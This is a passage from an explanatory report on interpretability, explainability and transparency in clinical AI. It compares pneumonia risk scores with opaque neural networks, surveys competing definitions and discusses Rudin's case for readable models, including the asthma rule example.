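# Interpretable, explainable and transparent AI in safety-critical medicine

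## Why some clinical AI cannot be read, and when that bears on safety

Clinical AI is software that takes in data about a patient, such as blood results, a scan or the text of a medical record, and returns a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment suggestion. It does this with a model, a mathematical function that developers usually fit to the records of past patients. Some models are short enough for a doctor to work through on paper. Others contain millions of numbers, and nobody, including the people who built them, can follow how they turn a patient's data into an answer. A model that people cannot follow is usually called a black box, or opaque model.

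Doctors, ethicists and regulators disagree about whether anyone should rely on an opaque model when a patient's life may depend on its output. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Pneumonia is a useful example of the disagreement because researchers have built both opaque and interpretable models for it.

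### A points score and a neural network

The CURB-65 score estimates the chance that an adult who comes to hospital with pneumonia will die within 30 days. The patient gets one point for each of five findings: confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol per litre, 30 or more breaths a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. CURB-65 and the longer Pneumonia Severity Index are still the most widely used ways of predicting how pneumonia will turn out, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* (Zhu, Bak and Gao, 2026).

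The developers of CURB-65 pooled the records of 1,068 patients from Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands, about 9% of whom had died within 30 days. They set some records aside and used the rest for a logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each finding is associated with death after allowing for the others. They started with four findings that earlier work had linked to death, found that age improved the prediction, and gave each of the five one point. They then tested the score on the records they had set aside. The death rate rose from under 1% at zero points to about 40% at four. The score also depended a good deal on human choices. For example, low blood albumin predicted death too, but the developers left it out because many hospitals do not offer the test routinely.

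In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) built a deep neural network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, using more than 100,000 images from a collection that covers 14 diseases. Each of the network's 121 layers multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. The standard version of its design has about 8 million weights, according to Lucid's *DenseNet-121*, a catalogue page for a machine-learning software library.

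A training program sets those weights; no person chooses them. They start at arbitrary values, or at values left over from an earlier task. The program runs a small batch of X-rays through the network, compares the outputs with the correct labels and measures the error. It then uses calculus to work out which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts each one slightly before taking the next batch. After many thousands of rounds, the error stops falling and the developers freeze the weights. Zhu and colleagues describe how early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and deeper layers to more intricate patterns, such as the shape of an abnormality in the lung. But no single weight stands for pneumonia the way one point of CURB-65 stands for confusion.

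Zhu and colleagues point out that the traditional scores do not account for complex interactions between findings or for risks that do not rise in a straight line. A model with enough weights can represent both, which is a reason to use one even though it is unwieldy.

A later network can be compared directly with CURB-65 because it also estimates the risk of death within 30 days, using a chest X-ray. Imaging Technology News (2023) shows the X-ray of a patient with a CURB-65 score of 4, which corresponds to a risk of around 40%. The network estimated 9%, and the patient recovered. AuntMinnie's *AI predicts mortality risk in pneumonia patients* describes the opposite case, a 78-year-old woman with a score of only 2 for whom the network estimated a risk of 42%. She died 11 days after her diagnosis.

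These two cases give a fair idea of what a doctor faces, though they were hand-picked and can't show which model is better. The doctor can trace the score of 4 to four bedside findings and dispute any of them. The 9% came with a saliency map, a coloured overlay of the parts of the image that most influenced the output. It highlighted the heart and liver, away from the pneumonia, and doesn't explain why those areas should make death less likely.

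### Kinds of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separated three reasons why people can fail to understand a system: its owner keeps it secret, they lack the technical training to read it, or machine learning works in a way and at a scale that nobody can follow. Secrecy can make even a tiny model opaque. CURB-65 would be a black box to any hospital that bought it as sealed software, though a contract or a law could require the seller to disclose how it works. Lack of training can be remedied by teaching or by asking a statistician.

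The developers of a network with 8 million weights could print every weight and every multiplication, so in one sense nothing is hidden. Blackman and Veerapen grant that someone could completely describe the inner workings of even the most complex program. But a complete description of a network this large would be far too long for a person to understand.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) further divides the opacity of such models into two kinds, using definitions from the researcher Anders Søgaard. A model has training opacity if experts who inspect it cannot say how its weights arose from its training data. It has inference opacity if they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Training opacity arises because the training procedure is sensitive to tiny changes in the data, even to the order in which the images arrive.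 Training again on the same 100,000 X-rays in a different order will produce different weights. Inference opacity arises because the model has more weights than a person can hold in short-term memory.

A model can be easy to read but hard to trace back to its data, or the reverse. A network with only two weights would be easy to read, but after thousands of small adjustments during training, nobody could say which patients' data had led to the final weights. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, has the opposite problem if it grows to a million branches. A statistician could recompute any one branch from the data, but no one could understand the whole tree.

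Inference opacity is the more urgent problem at the bedside, because it stops the doctor from checking an individual patient's result. Training opacity is more of a problem for developers and regulators. A company that retrains its model on new data cannot predict what will change, so it has to test the model again.

CURB-65 has neither kind of opacity. Anyone can see that raised urea adds a point, but the score does not include the physiological reason people with raised urea die more often.

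### How researchers measure accuracy

Since a doctor cannot check an opaque model by reading it, they have to rely heavily on test results, and three measures are very common. Suppose a model gives nine patients a score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. The four patients with pneumonia score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five without it score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The hospital counts any score of 0.5 or more as positive.

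Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here three out of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here four out of five, or 80%. Changing the cut-off to improve one tends to worsen the other. If the hospital lowers the cut-off to 0.25, the model catches all four cases but raises two false alarms instead of one, so specificity drops to 60%.

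The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance over every possible cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The nine patients make 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The patient with the disease scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

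Zhu and colleagues list an AUC of 0.851 for a successor to CheXNet at detecting pneumonia, compared with 0.823 for radiologists. The margins of error overlap, so it is fairer to call the result a draw. AuntMinnie reports AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80 for the network that predicts death. CURB-65 had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.73 on the same patients, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three groups on which the developers tested the network.

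A good AUC still leaves out things a doctor needs to know, such as the chance that a flag is right. This chance, called precision or positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is. Among the nine patients, three of the four flags were right. If the same model, with the same 75% sensitivity and 80% specificity, were applied to 1,000 people of whom 20 have pneumonia, it would flag 15 of the 20, along with 196 of the 980 who are well. Only about 7% of its flags would be right.

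Calibration is another gap. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 42% risk of death, about 42 in 100 die. Halving every risk a model produces would not change its AUC, because the ranking would stay the same, but every patient would appear half as likely to die. Of the 18 diagnostic studies that Zhu and colleagues tabulate, 16 did not report calibration.

### When an error becomes a safety problem

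Here, a use of clinical AI is safety-critical if an error can cause serious harm and there may be little time to correct it. Using the same model can be safety-critical in one setting and not in another. A network that sorts old X-rays for a research archive can be wrong one time in five without hurting anyone. If the same network helps an emergency department decide who goes home, a falsely low risk estimate may send a patient away in the last hours when treatment would have worked. A falsely high estimate mostly takes up a hospital bed unnecessarily. The first error is worse, which is a reason to accept more false alarms in exchange for higher sensitivity.

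Hatherley and colleagues draw on the philosopher Maya Krishnan's list of worries about how opacity adds to the danger. Doctors who cannot follow a model's reasoning may have no justification for accepting its output. They may not notice that the output rests on bias or on a spurious pattern in the data. And if they disagree with the output, they have no rational way to settle whether it is right. The patient with four points and a predicted risk of 9% illustrates this last problem. Hatherley and colleagues add that, in some situations, good information about a model's reliability may be enough to justify accepting or overriding its output, even if the doctor cannot see how the model works.

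How much these worries matter depends on who acts on the output. An autonomous system carries out its own decision, as an insulin pump does when it adjusts a dose unprompted. An advisory system, or clinical decision support, gives information to a clinician, who decides. Autonomy and opacity are separate properties. An insulin pump could dose by a formula anyone can read, and a radiologist could use an opaque network's output as a second opinion.

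Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments against opaque models treat the two questions as one. One such argument is that patients must be able to understand and appeal a decision about scarce treatment, which an opaque model makes impossible. This is a strong objection to a model that allocates the treatment by itself, but a much weaker one if a doctor allocates it with the model's output as one consideration, since the patient can still ask the doctor for reasons. Blackman and Veerapen accept the case against autonomous black boxes but reject its extension to all opaque clinical AI.

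They also argue from a dilemma about treatment recommendations. If the doctor has other relevant knowledge, an opaque output does not stop the doctor from using it and explaining the plan. If the doctor has none, an explanation is useless because the doctor could not assess it. The second claim seems hasty, since a doctor with no independent view of a patient's prognosis could still be suspicious of a pneumonia prediction based on the liver.

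The distinction is also less clear in practice. People tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, a habit called automation bias, and Blackman and Veerapen themselves cite evidence that clinicians have trouble telling accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. If a doctor has 30 seconds and no means of checking the output, it is advice in name only. Having a human make the decision is therefore a better answer to the objection about appeals than to the objection about errors.

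People who agree on all of this still demand four different things. Some, such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, hold that people must be able to read a model directly if it is used for high-stakes decisions. Others would allow an opaque model if its outputs come with explanations that users can understand. Advocates of disclosure want makers to reveal how they built and tested a system, so that outsiders can judge it. Others, including the ethicist Alex John London, put performance first and ask only for rigorous proof that the model works.

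## What interpretable, explainable and transparent mean

Three of those four demands depend on the words interpretable, explainable and transparent, and specialists define all three in conflicting ways. In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (2022), Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues compared the definitions in 16 earlier works. Some of these works treat interpretable and explainable as synonyms, but more of them distinguish the two. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues complain that even they find the literature hard to follow, because papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa.

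### One alert built three ways

Suppose a hospital wants software that monitors patients on its general wards and alerts staff when someone is likely to die or need intensive care within a day. It has three products to choose from, all invented for this example.

The points score is a one-page table. Its developers published it in a journal with a description of the patients they used and their test results. A patient who is breathing 26 times a minute scores 3 points. An oxygen saturation of 92% adds 2, a pulse of 115 adds 2 and a systolic blood pressure of 105 adds 1. The total is 8, which sets off the alert because the threshold is 7.

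The undocumented network is a neural network that a company sells as sealed software. It gives the same patient a risk of 31%, compared with a ward average of 4%. It also displays an attribution, which assigns each input a share of the difference between the two: 12 percentage points for the breathing rate, 8 for the oxygen level, 5 for the pulse and 2 for everything else. The company won't say which patients it trained the network on or how it tested it.

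The documented network also gives a risk of 31%, and nothing else. But its developers have published its weights, the make-up of its training data, its results at several hospitals and for different patient groups, and a list of its known failures.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Many later definitions start from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in which the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) argued that the word "interpretability" covers several properties and divided them into two broad kinds. He used "transparency" to mean some understanding of how the model works, and "post hoc explanation" to mean further information that people extract from a trained model.

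Lipton's transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or the way it learned. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. A nurse can do this with the points score in under a minute. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human patience varies only within limits, and a model that needs millions of multiplications is not simulatable for anyone.

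A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as in "3 points for very fast breathing". Lipton warns against trusting this intuition too far, because an input's weight depends on which other inputs the model includes. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

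Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model reaches a single best solution, but they have no such guarantee for a deep network. A model without algorithmic transparency has much the same problem as one with training opacity.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with 5,000 inputs is algorithmically transparent, but no one could simulate it. A formula with four inputs is easy to compute by hand, but if each input is an obscure mixture of 50 lab results, the person computing it will not know what the result means. Lipton therefore denied that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature.

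Later authors kept Lipton's terms but changed their meanings. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Arrieta and colleagues arranged the three properties as nested levels, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The formula with four obscure inputs is a counterexample to this nesting, at least on Lipton's definitions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton for algorithmic transparency but defines it as an open mathematical path from input to output. The documented network arguably meets that definition, since anyone can download its weights and check the arithmetic, but it is not algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense.

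Lipton's category of post hoc explanations includes written reasons, pictures of what a network has learned, maps of which parts of a given input mattered, and similar past cases. He pointed out that people's explanations of their own decisions are also post hoc. When a doctor gives reasons for a diagnosis, the process that produced the reasons may differ from the one that produced the diagnosis. Lipton saw this as a reason both to value such explanations and to be wary of them, because people are good at giving respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds.

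Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it in terms that people understand. This definition covers both readable models and explanations added to opaque ones. If the ward staff understand the attribution, the undocumented network is interpretable in this sense. Rudin would disagree, because she holds that adding an explanation to an opaque model does not make the model interpretable.

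A definition that depends on human understanding needs some way of measuring it, and Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that the field was relying on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of test:

- In an application-grounded test, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- In a human-grounded test, ordinary people do a simplified task. For example, they see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output.
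- In a functionally grounded test, nobody takes part, and researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability such as the depth of a decision tree.

The last kind is the cheapest, but it assumes that someone has already shown the stand-in to track human understanding.

Users also vary in what they accept as an explanation. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) draws on earlier interviews in which one intensive-care clinician wanted to see the equation and its weights. In the same interviews, clinicians regarded a certainty score as a sort of explanation. By that standard, the documented network would become explainable if it displayed "31%, give or take 6". This seems too generous, because a margin of error helps a nurse decide how far to rely on the number but gives no reason for it.

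### The scheme of Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) treats explainability as a broad concept. By its definition, an AI system is explainable if the model that makes the predictions is itself interpretable, or if the system comes with an added explanation that is both interpretable and faithful to the model.

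Each of these requirements has two parts. An explanation is interpretable if it has:

- **Clarity.** It gives a single, unambiguous rationale, and similar cases get similar rationales. The undocumented network would fall short if two patients with nearly identical readings and risks got very different attributions.
- **Parsimony.** It is compact enough to take in. Four bars on a screen are parsimonious and 400 are not.

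It has fidelity, the authors' word for faithfulness, if it has:

- **Completeness.** It contains enough information to compute the model's output for a given input.
- **Soundness.** What it tells the user about the model is true.

Completeness is the most demanding of the four. Suppose the patient's breathing slows from 26 to 20 breaths a minute, a rate that scores no points. Anyone with the table can work out that the total falls from 8 to 5 and that the alert will stop. The attribution gives 12 percentage points to a breathing rate of 26, but it does not show what the network would predict at a rate of 20. The predicted risk might fall by 3, 12 or 20 percentage points, depending on how the network combines breathing rate with its other inputs.

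Markus and colleagues accept that attributions explain a model only in part and so do not satisfy completeness. If fidelity strictly requires completeness, no attribution is faithful, and the undocumented network isn't explainable after all. Nor is any other opaque model whose only explanations are attributions, which make up most post hoc methods. Yet Markus and colleagues list attributions among the methods of explainable AI. They probably regard the properties as matters of degree, since they write that a developer who chooses post hoc explanation gives up some explainability.

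Another option is to train a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the network. Markus and colleagues count the tree as complete because staff can compute an answer from it. The tree is weaker on soundness, which developers can measure as the share of patients for whom the tree and the network give the same prediction. If they agree on 95 patients in 100, the tree misdescribes the network for the other five, and a nurse cannot tell which five. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

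The trade association ITI (2022) uses a much looser definition, under which a system is explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a way people understand. The undocumented network easily meets this definition. A company could therefore call its product explainable in good faith while a researcher using the stricter scheme says it isn't, without either being wrong about the product.

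### One patient or all patients, built in or added later

Explanations can be local or global. A local explanation, such as the attribution for the patient with the 31% risk, covers one output. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general, for example with a graph of how the network's average estimate changes as breathing gets faster.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that local and global explanations serve different purposes. Someone justifying a particular decision needs a local explanation, while someone looking for bias or trying to learn about a disease may need a global one. A nurse wants to know why the alert went off for this patient. The hospital's safety committee wants to know whether the network generally underestimates the risk for older people, and it would learn little from reading attributions one at a time.

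Global and local explanations can't fully replace each other. Markus and colleagues note that people can apply a global explanation to an individual patient, but that it will be less accurate than a local one. A local explanation, however, may change sharply between similar cases. Lipton gives the example of a saliency map, which can look very different after a single pixel changes. An interpretable model provides both kinds of explanation, because the table of points shows how the score treats every patient and the itemised total shows how it treated this one.

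The other distinction is where an explanation comes from. A built-in explanation, such as the itemised total, is part of the model's own computation. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. Attributions and imitation models are both post hoc. So are explanations by example, which may show a doctor similar past patients or describe a small change that would have altered the output, such as "if the breathing rate had been 20, the alert would not have gone off".

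A built-in explanation can still mislead. Some networks assign attention weights to the parts of their input while they compute a prediction, and these weights determine how much each part counts at that step. In a review of AI that analyses digital images of tissue slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) class attention weights as partly built in, since no separate method produces them. But they warn that a high weight does not prove that a region drove the prediction, and they want researchers to check maps of these weights as thoroughly as any post hoc explanation.

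Some authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" to mark the difference between global and local. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), interpretability concerns the overall behaviour of a model and explainability the reason for a single prediction. This usage differs from Lipton's and Rudin's because, under it, a graph of average risk against breathing rate would contribute to the interpretability of a network that nobody can read.

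### Transparency as disclosure

So far, transparency has meant that people can understand the model. Markus and colleagues also use the word this way, calling a model transparent if it is interpretable by itself. In 2024, however, medical device regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain jointly defined transparency as the degree to which a maker clearly communicates appropriate information about a device to the relevant audiences. This information includes the device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. The definition appears in the US FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*.

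The regulators use "logic" to mean information about how the device reached an output. Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain this logic in a way that people can understand, and both are "aspects of transparency". This reverses the order in Markus and colleagues' scheme, where a transparent model is one way to achieve explainability. For the regulators, explainability is one contribution to transparency, and a device need not be explainable if no account of its logic is available.

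Transparency in the regulators' sense also requires clear communication. If the developers of the documented network had disclosed everything in a 900-page file that no ward manager could use, they would have achieved little transparency.

International standards treat disclosure in a similar way but arrange the terms differently again. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. It makes explainability the umbrella term and defines it as the property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. According to a note in the standard, explainability methods need not produce explanations, since they may instead enable people to interpret the system for themselves. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) describes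 the kinds of information that people with an interest in an AI system may need. A definition proposed on the AI Standards Hub, a British forum on standards, instead makes interpretability the goal and explainability methods one technical means of reaching it.

Innani and colleagues separate the three terms most clearly. They treat interpretability as a property of the model, explainability as a property of the evidence that accompanies an output, and transparency as a property of the whole system, which a maker achieves through documents. Their two examples closely match the alerts. A product that comes with heatmaps is explainable but not transparent if the vendor withholds its design and training data. A model with billions of published weights may be transparent but impossible for anyone to interpret.

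Their review, however, partly credits Lipton with the idea of transparency as a property of the system, although his transparency was about the mechanism of the model. It also allows a second kind of interpretability, in which an opaque network qualifies if a pathologist can recognise its output, such as a count of dividing cells. This is useful because the pathologist can check the count against the slide, but they still can't see how the network arrived at it. A predicted risk of death, such as 31%, doesn't allow even that check, because no one can see the risk by looking at the patient.

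### Causability, justifiability and contestability

Innani and colleagues define four more terms, which cover what people do with an explanation and with the system around it.

An explanation is causally valid if the features it highlights influence the output. Someone could test this for the undocumented network by replacing the breathing rate of 26 with a normal one and checking whether the predicted risk falls. Innani and colleagues distinguish causal validity from fidelity, but they suggest much the same test for both, so the distinction is hard to maintain.

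An explanation has causability, a term from the computer scientist Andreas Holzinger and colleagues, if it helps an expert form a useful and medically meaningful idea of what caused the output. An explanation can be causally valid without having much causability, and vice versa. Suppose the network relies heavily on the time of day at which a nurse took the readings, because nurses take extra readings at night from patients who worry them. An attribution that reveals this is causally valid but low in causability, since the hour has no obvious bearing on the patient's lungs. The opposite case is more dangerous, because if the attribution highlights the breathing rate when the network ignored it, the staff will find the explanation sensible and have no reason to doubt it.

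A system is justifiable if a hospital can defend using it with evidence such as clinical tests, results for different groups of patients, regulatory approval and fit with the accepted standard of care. Innani and colleagues add that a heatmap may support this defence but is not enough on its own. The hospital might well be able to justify using the documented network without any explanations, but it would have trouble justifying the undocumented network, even if the nurses found the attributions helpful.

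Contestability is the ability of clinicians and patients to inspect, challenge, override or appeal an output. It depends on how the hospital organizes its work, such as whether a nurse can dismiss an alert without penalty, whether the software records the disagreement, and whether anyone reviews it. Lipton complained in 2016 that research on interpretability had hardly addressed contestability. He thought an explanation could support a challenge only if it made falsifiable claims and a successful challenge changed the decision.

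The three alerts give people different grounds for a challenge. With the points score, a nurse who notices that the oxygen sensor has slipped off the patient's finger can subtract the 2 points. A user of the undocumented network may also notice the large share for oxygen and check the sensor, but will have to run the software again to find out how much the faulty reading changed the result. The documented network does not point to the oxygen reading, but its documents may support a different objection, for example that its training data included no pregnant women and this patient is pregnant. Disclosure can therefore help someone contest an individual output even though it does not explain that output.

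### What the confusion costs

Graziani and colleagues use a vehicle to illustrate the gap between professions. Asked how transparent it is, an engineer would think of the pistons and how the parts combine in the engine, while a legislator would think of what the driver has been told about starting, stopping and steering. Professions differ over the alerts in the same way, as the verdicts under several of the definitions show.

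| Property and whose definition | Points score | Undocumented network | Documented network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable: Doshi-Velez and Kim | Yes | Yes, if staff understand the attribution | No |
| Interpretable: Innani and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Explainable: Markus and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No |
| Transparent: Markus and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Transparent: FDA and its partners | Yes | Slightly | Largely |
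| Transparent: Innani and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose the hospital's purchasing contract requires a "transparent" alert. An engineer on the panel rejects the documented network because nobody can follow its calculations. A colleague who deals with regulators accepts it because its documents are in order. If they never discuss the word, they may both sign the contract believing they agree. The ward staff could be worse off still. A nurse who is told that the alert is transparent might reasonably expect to find out why it went off, but the documented network cannot provide that information.

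Conversely, people can mistake a readable score for a well-documented one. A hospital might pass around a card with a points table whose origins everyone has forgotten. An engineer would call the score transparent because anyone can read it, but nobody could say which patients' data it was based on or whether it had ever worked on patients like the hospital's own.

Innani and colleagues argue that unclear terms also make it harder to decide how much evidence about explanations a regulator should require for approval. For example, a manufacturer that promises explainability may submit heatmaps when the reviewer expected proof that the heatmaps are faithful.

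### The usage adopted here

From here on, an interpretable model is one whose workings a person can read and follow without an added explanation. This definition combines Lipton's simulatability and decomposability and leaves out his algorithmic transparency. Being able to check a network's answers does not make the network interpretable.

An explainable system gives reasons for its outputs in a form its users understand, usually through an added explanation. These reasons need not be true to the model, although Markus and colleagues' definition requires them to be. Faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, is treated here as a separate property. If the definition required faithfulness, it would rule out explainable systems that give false explanations, but whether explainable systems do this is one of the main points in dispute.

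A system is transparent if its makers have disclosed enough for others to judge it, including its purpose, data, testing, limits and, where available, its logic. This definition follows the regulators and Innani and colleagues, and departs from Lipton and much of the technical literature. A model that an engineer would call transparent because people can read it is called interpretable in this report.

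By these definitions, the points score has all three properties, although the forgotten card would be interpretable and explainable but not transparent. The undocumented network is only explainable, and the documented network is only transparent. None of these properties implies that an alert is accurate. The points score could have all three and still miss half of the patients who deteriorate.

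## The view that high-stakes models must be readable in themselves

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that explanations added to an opaque model are unreliable, and that an interpretable model can usually replace it with little or no loss of accuracy. If she is right on both counts, a hospital has little reason to accept a black box, however well its maker explains it.

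### Why Rudin distrusts added explanations

A simple model trained to imitate a network, such as the decision tree described earlier, misdescribes the network wherever the two disagree. Rudin concludes that explanations "must be wrong" because some disagreement is unavoidable. She argues that if the imitation gave the network's answer for every possible patient, the hospital could use it instead of the network.

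An imitation of a model can also reproduce its answers for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks they may have been mistaken, because COMPAS could have used age and criminal record, which are correlated with race, in a way that a linear model cannot capture. Similarly, an imitation of a pneumonia model could base its prediction on the patient living in a nursing home when the original model had used only the patient's age.

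This is a good argument against imitations, but "must be wrong" is too strong for explanations that merely leave things out. "This network does not use the patient's sex" may be true even though nobody could compute a prediction from it. In Markus and colleagues' terms, it is sound but incomplete. Rudin also infers that doctors who cannot trust the explanations cannot trust the model, but this doesn't follow if they have good test results for the model.

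Rudin's practical objections don't depend on this logic. Doctors often have information that the model lacks, for example that a patient with pneumonia has just finished chemotherapy. A doctor who uses CURB-65 can see that it doesn't include chemotherapy and can adjust for it. With an opaque model, the doctor may not know whether the estimate already accounts for it. Rudin also worries about typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if people get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. However, this is an objection to long models, and it would apply equally to a readable one with 130 inputs.

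### The asthma rule

The best-known medical case for readable models comes from a large American project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in their 2015 paper *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

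The researchers changed their minds about the neural networks because of another model the project was testing, a program that learned if-then rules. The rules were less accurate than the networks, but anyone could read them. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than pneumonia patients in general because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Without hospital care, their risk was much higher than average. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' death rate.

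The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or removing asthma from the inputs. But they worried about faults they had not found. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and nobody would have known. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

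### How an additive model exposes the rule

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model they hoped would be readable and as accurate as a network. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and recorded 46 facts about each, from age and medical history to blood tests and X-ray findings. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

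The model was a generalised additive model with some added pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

- **E[y]** is the patient's probability of death. The outcome y is 1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who survives, and E means its expected value.
- **g** converts the probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log odds can take any value, so the model can add up as many contributions as it likes without ending up with a probability below 0 or above 1.
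- **β₀** is the starting score for every patient. A starting risk of 10% corresponds to about −2.2.
- **fⱼ(xⱼ)** is the contribution of a single input, such as age. The training program learns a separate curve for each input. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.
- **fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)** is the extra contribution of two inputs together, which people can view as a coloured grid. One grid showed that cancer added most to the risk of the youngest patients. The model used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

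For an 86-year-old with a temperature above 41.5 °C, age adds about 0.35 to the starting score of −2.2, and the fever adds about 1. If everything else comes to zero, the total is −0.85, which corresponds to a risk of 30%. If the patient also has asthma and the model subtracts 0.3 for it (an invented figure), the risk falls to 24%. A doctor looking at the asthma graph would see that it wrongly lowers the risk, and could ask the developers to set it to zero, which restores the 30%, or to redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because every graph averages zero across the training patients, removing one does not shift the general level of the predictions.

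The model had learned the asthma pattern. It had also learned to associate chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. Researchers on the 1990s project had not recognised either problem, even though they were working with readable models. A readable model lets people notice a fault, but someone still has to look in the right place and know enough medicine to see that the pattern is wrong.

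Some of the graphs revealed oddities in the data. The heart rate graph showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero. The age graph jumped at 67, perhaps because people retire and change their insurance at about that age, or by chance. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading such graphs as evidence of causes because they depend on which other inputs the model includes, as the weights do in Lipton's flu example.

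Correlations between inputs can also undermine a repair. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 442,067 Americans to a health survey to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. They tested the explainable boosting machine, the current version of the additive model. Despite its name, it is interpretable in the sense used here. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that its breakdown of a prediction is exact, because the prediction is the sum of the contributions. At the chosen threshold, the model identified 75.4% of the women who had had a heart attack and 89.0% of the men. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 4.3 but did not close it, because other inputs acted as stand-ins for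 sex. A further adjustment for each group reduced it to 1.0. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and they also reduced the gap to 1.1 points for an opaque model. This suggests that people may not need a readable model to fix a fault they already know about.

### Was the rule wrong?

London denies that the asthma rule was a mistake. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he points out that the data reflected the probability of death under standard medical practice, which was in fact lower for asthmatic patients. Calling the model biased assumes that it should have estimated a risk independent of current care. London adds that if the data had included more about each patient's treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is very dangerous without intensive care.

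He is right about what the model predicted. But the prediction was meant to help decide whom to admit, and for that a hospital needs to know what would happen to a patient it sends home. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also gone to intensive care.

Treatment data would have helped only if enough asthmatic patients had gone without intensive care for the model to learn what happened to them. There may have been very few such patients, since hospitals usually sent asthmatics directly to intensive care. Someone would also first have had to realise that treatment was the missing information, which the researchers did in this case by reading a rule.

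London's reply does show that readability alone corrected nothing. The rules, the logistic regression and the additive model learned the same pattern that the networks presumably did, because they all learned from the same records.

### Points scores and readable image models

Additive models are one of several designs that Rudin would accept. The simplest is the points score. Doctors have built hundreds of these, mostly by hand, and Rudin's group wrote a program called RiskSLIM to build them automatically. It looks for the table of whole-number points, each between −10 and 10, that minimises

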